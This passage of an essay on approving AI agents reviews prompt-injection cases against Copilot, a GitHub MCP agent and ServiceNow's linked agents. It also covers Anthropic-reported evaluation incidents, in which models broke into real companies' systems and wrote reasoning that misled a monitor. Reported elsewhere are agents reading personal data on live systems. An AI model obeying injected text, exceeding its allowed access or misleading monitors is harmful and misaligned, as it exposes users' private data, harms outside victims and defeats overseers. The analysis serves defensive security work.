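Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the researchers reported it, and published an advisory on June 11. It said there was no evidence that attackers had used the flaw. A lack of complaints alone would be weak evidence, because a victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image, but Microsoft could presumably also check its own records.

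More than 10,000 businesses had connected Copilot to their work by mid-2024. A careful reviewer at any of them could have noticed that it read both email from strangers and private files, two of the three ingredients of Willison's trifecta. The reviewer might then have asked for outside email to be kept out of Copilot's searches, though this would have meant losing some useful answers. But no customer could easily have discovered what the Teams service would fetch. Only Microsoft could see across enough of its own systems to find the whole route.

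If 10,000 customers had each reviewed the agent themselves, they would therefore have repeated much the same work and still missed the most important fact. The central fix protected all of them at once without requiring them to do anything, but they all depended on how quickly Microsoft acted.

### One agent with two kinds of project

GitHub is a website where developers store code in public and private projects. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that an agent connected to GitHub could copy private information into a public project. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a developer who asks an agent to look at the reports users have posted about a public project. A stranger's report contains instructions, and the agent follows them and copies details from the developer's private projects into the public one. In the demonstration, these details included the account owner's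 salary and a plan to move to South America.

Everything in the chain was legitimate. The connector was GitHub's official one, the developer had given the agent access to both public and private projects, and GitHub lets anyone post a report on a public project. The approval consisted mostly of the developer's own choices, so it was less formal than a company's security review. Invariant Labs stresses that the problem arises "even with fully trusted tools" and that GitHub couldn't solve it by fixing the connector alone.

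Either a pre-launch review of this deployment or a pre-approved pattern could have caught the flaw. A review could have caught it because the danger was already visible in the single agent's permissions. For a pattern, Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, which software can enforce. This rule would block tasks that involve two projects, and a team would have to check that the agent doesn't carry notes from one session to the next.

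The developer could also review each action. Claude Desktop, the program in the demonstration, asks for permission before each use of a tool by default, but users can choose "always allow". DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers suspected many do. Approving each action is the most detailed kind of case-by-case review, but it would have worked only for users who kept it switched on.

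In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning agents' calls involving public repositories for secrets such as passwords and access keys. This blocks the most damaging leaks, but it probably would not have stopped the one in the demonstration, because a salary doesn't look like a password or access key.

### Agents that could recruit one another

ServiceNow sells software for handling requests inside companies, such as IT tickets, and its Now Assist product includes ready-made agents. The security company AppOmni tested two of them, one that reads and categorises tickets and another that can read, create and change records. A test user with few privileges wrote a ticket that contained hidden instructions. When an administrator asked the first agent to handle the ticket, it had the second agent copy the contents of a restricted ticket into the test user's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against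 such instructions was on throughout.

This is close to the earlier example of Pattern A and Pattern B, except that nobody had to connect the two agents. By default, agents published to the same channel join the same team and are "discoverable", so others on the team can call on them. They normally act with the privileges of the person who started the conversation, here the administrator, and not those of the person who wrote the ticket. In other tests, AppOmni's researcher got agents to email data out and to give a user administrator rights.

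AppOmni disclosed the finding in November 2025 and reported no real theft. ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation. Aaron Costello, the researcher, said "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" (The Hacker News, 2025). That description is fair, but it also means that customers had to change their own settings rather than wait for a repair.

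Reviewers would probably have approved both agents if they had reviewed each one separately. The first only sorts tickets, and the second is powerful but was available only to administrators in the test. A reviewer had to know about the default grouping or look at the whole team of agents to find the danger.

Once the problem was known, a pattern would work better than individual review. Its author could require that powerful agents not be discoverable, and a checker could confirm this from the settings in seconds. AppOmni recommends splitting agents into small teams, each for one task. Splitting ten agents into five teams of two reduces the number of pairs that can interact from 45 to five. AppOmni also recommends that a person approve each use of tools that change records or send email.

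A system-wide ServiceNow setting, off by default, can override that last safeguard. When it is on, an agent runs all its tools without supervision if even one of them is set to run that way. An administrator who turned it on could therefore remove the human check from agents that reviewers had approved because they had one. The pattern should cover system-wide settings, and a change to any of them should trigger a new review of every affected agent.

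### Anthropic's test incidents

Before Anthropic releases a model, it measures how well the model can hack. The model is given a fictional target and must break in to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic removes the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks for these exercises, which is reasonable if the model can't reach anything real. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside partner that built the environments.

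On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in which models broke into real systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth. No customer was using the agents, but the victims were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
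- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. It used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 after it was unable to abort its task.

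Anthropic searched for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped a test environment. A search of 141,006 test runs found the first three incidents. The two victims that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed nothing. The search missed a set of runs with internet access, which contained the fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

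In this incident, a review of the deployment would have caught the problem if the reviewer had tried to open an outside website from inside the environment, which takes a minute. Reading the documents would not have helped, because the instructions wrongly stated that there was no internet access. The decision to remove the safeguards assumed that the environment was sealed, but nobody had confirmed that it was.

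Anthropic also had plenty of time to intervene during the exercises. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor that checked network traffic hourly could have stopped every attack partway through, though it might not have prevented the first break-in.

Anthropic had also audited the models themselves before release, but this more thorough kind of review gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, largely because the models' written reasoning described the real internet as part of the simulation. The September assessment found that this reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

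The same written reasoning could mislead a reviewer. Anthropic tested a new automated monitor that reads this reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements about a simulation were persuasive. A monitor that directly blocked dangerous actions reliably caught this behaviour. Reviewers should likewise give more weight to an agent's actions than to its explanation.

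Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. Partners that test pre-release models without the usual safeguards must now verify the isolation before every evaluation, state which targets are in scope, and monitor the runs live. They should also write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), since a description can be false.

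This fix is closer to a pre-approved pattern with a strict check that each deployment matches it than to individual review. Partners may run an evaluation thousands of times, which is too many for anyone to study each run from scratch, but a script can test the network every time. The old arrangement was also a kind of pattern, and it set the right condition but didn't include a check that the condition was met.

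Anthropic's training work, described in the same post, shows how individual review can fail under pressure. Automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, and a person decided on each warning. By spring 2026, teams were producing new environments faster than the company could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. It also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Its response combined the two methods. Every environment now has to follow a common specification, and each repaired one needed a new certification before it could be used in training.

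### What incident reports leave out

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. The cases show that such damage happens, but as with medical-device recalls, the count can't be turned into a rate without a denominator. Comparing approval methods would also require data on how each agent was approved.

Anthropic's search comes closer to a rate, since it found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Even this figure is hard to use, because many of those runs presumably took place in environments that really were sealed, where the models could not attack anyone. The rate among runs with an open connection could be far higher.

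Incident reports also depend on somebody noticing the incident. Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) covers a disclosure by India's cybersecurity agency that agents from several AI developers had read personal data and confidential records on live systems. The agency said the affected organisations couldn't detect this on their own. It learned of the cases from the developers' voluntary reports and its own search. WorkOS, by contrast, noticed an unusual number of queries to its customer database and traced them to the tool the agent had entered.

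Better detection can make a safer company look more dangerous. Suppose two companies each have ten leaks in a year. The first uses pre-approved patterns, registers every agent and detects eight of the leaks, while the second reviews agents individually, keeps poor logs and detects two. Judged by their incident reports, pre-approval would look four times as risky. If the company using patterns had the poor logs instead, individual review would look riskier.

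The demonstrations aren't a representative sample either. Researchers tend to study popular products, and Invariant Labs and AppOmni both sell tools that address the problems they found. The vendors could reproduce the flaws, so this is no reason to doubt them, but it may affect which flaws become public. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, lists the ServiceNow finding as "risk research, not an incident report". Some near misses are never published, such as when an agent tries to send private data to a stranger but fails because the address is misspelled.

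Harm that an approval process prevented is even harder to see. A company whose reviewer refused to connect Drift to its customer records in 2024 would have escaped the 2025 theft, but neither that escape nor the sales it lost by doing without the chatbot would appear in an incident report. To count either, companies would have to record which agents they refused or changed and why, and later compare those records with what happened to similar agents elsewhere.
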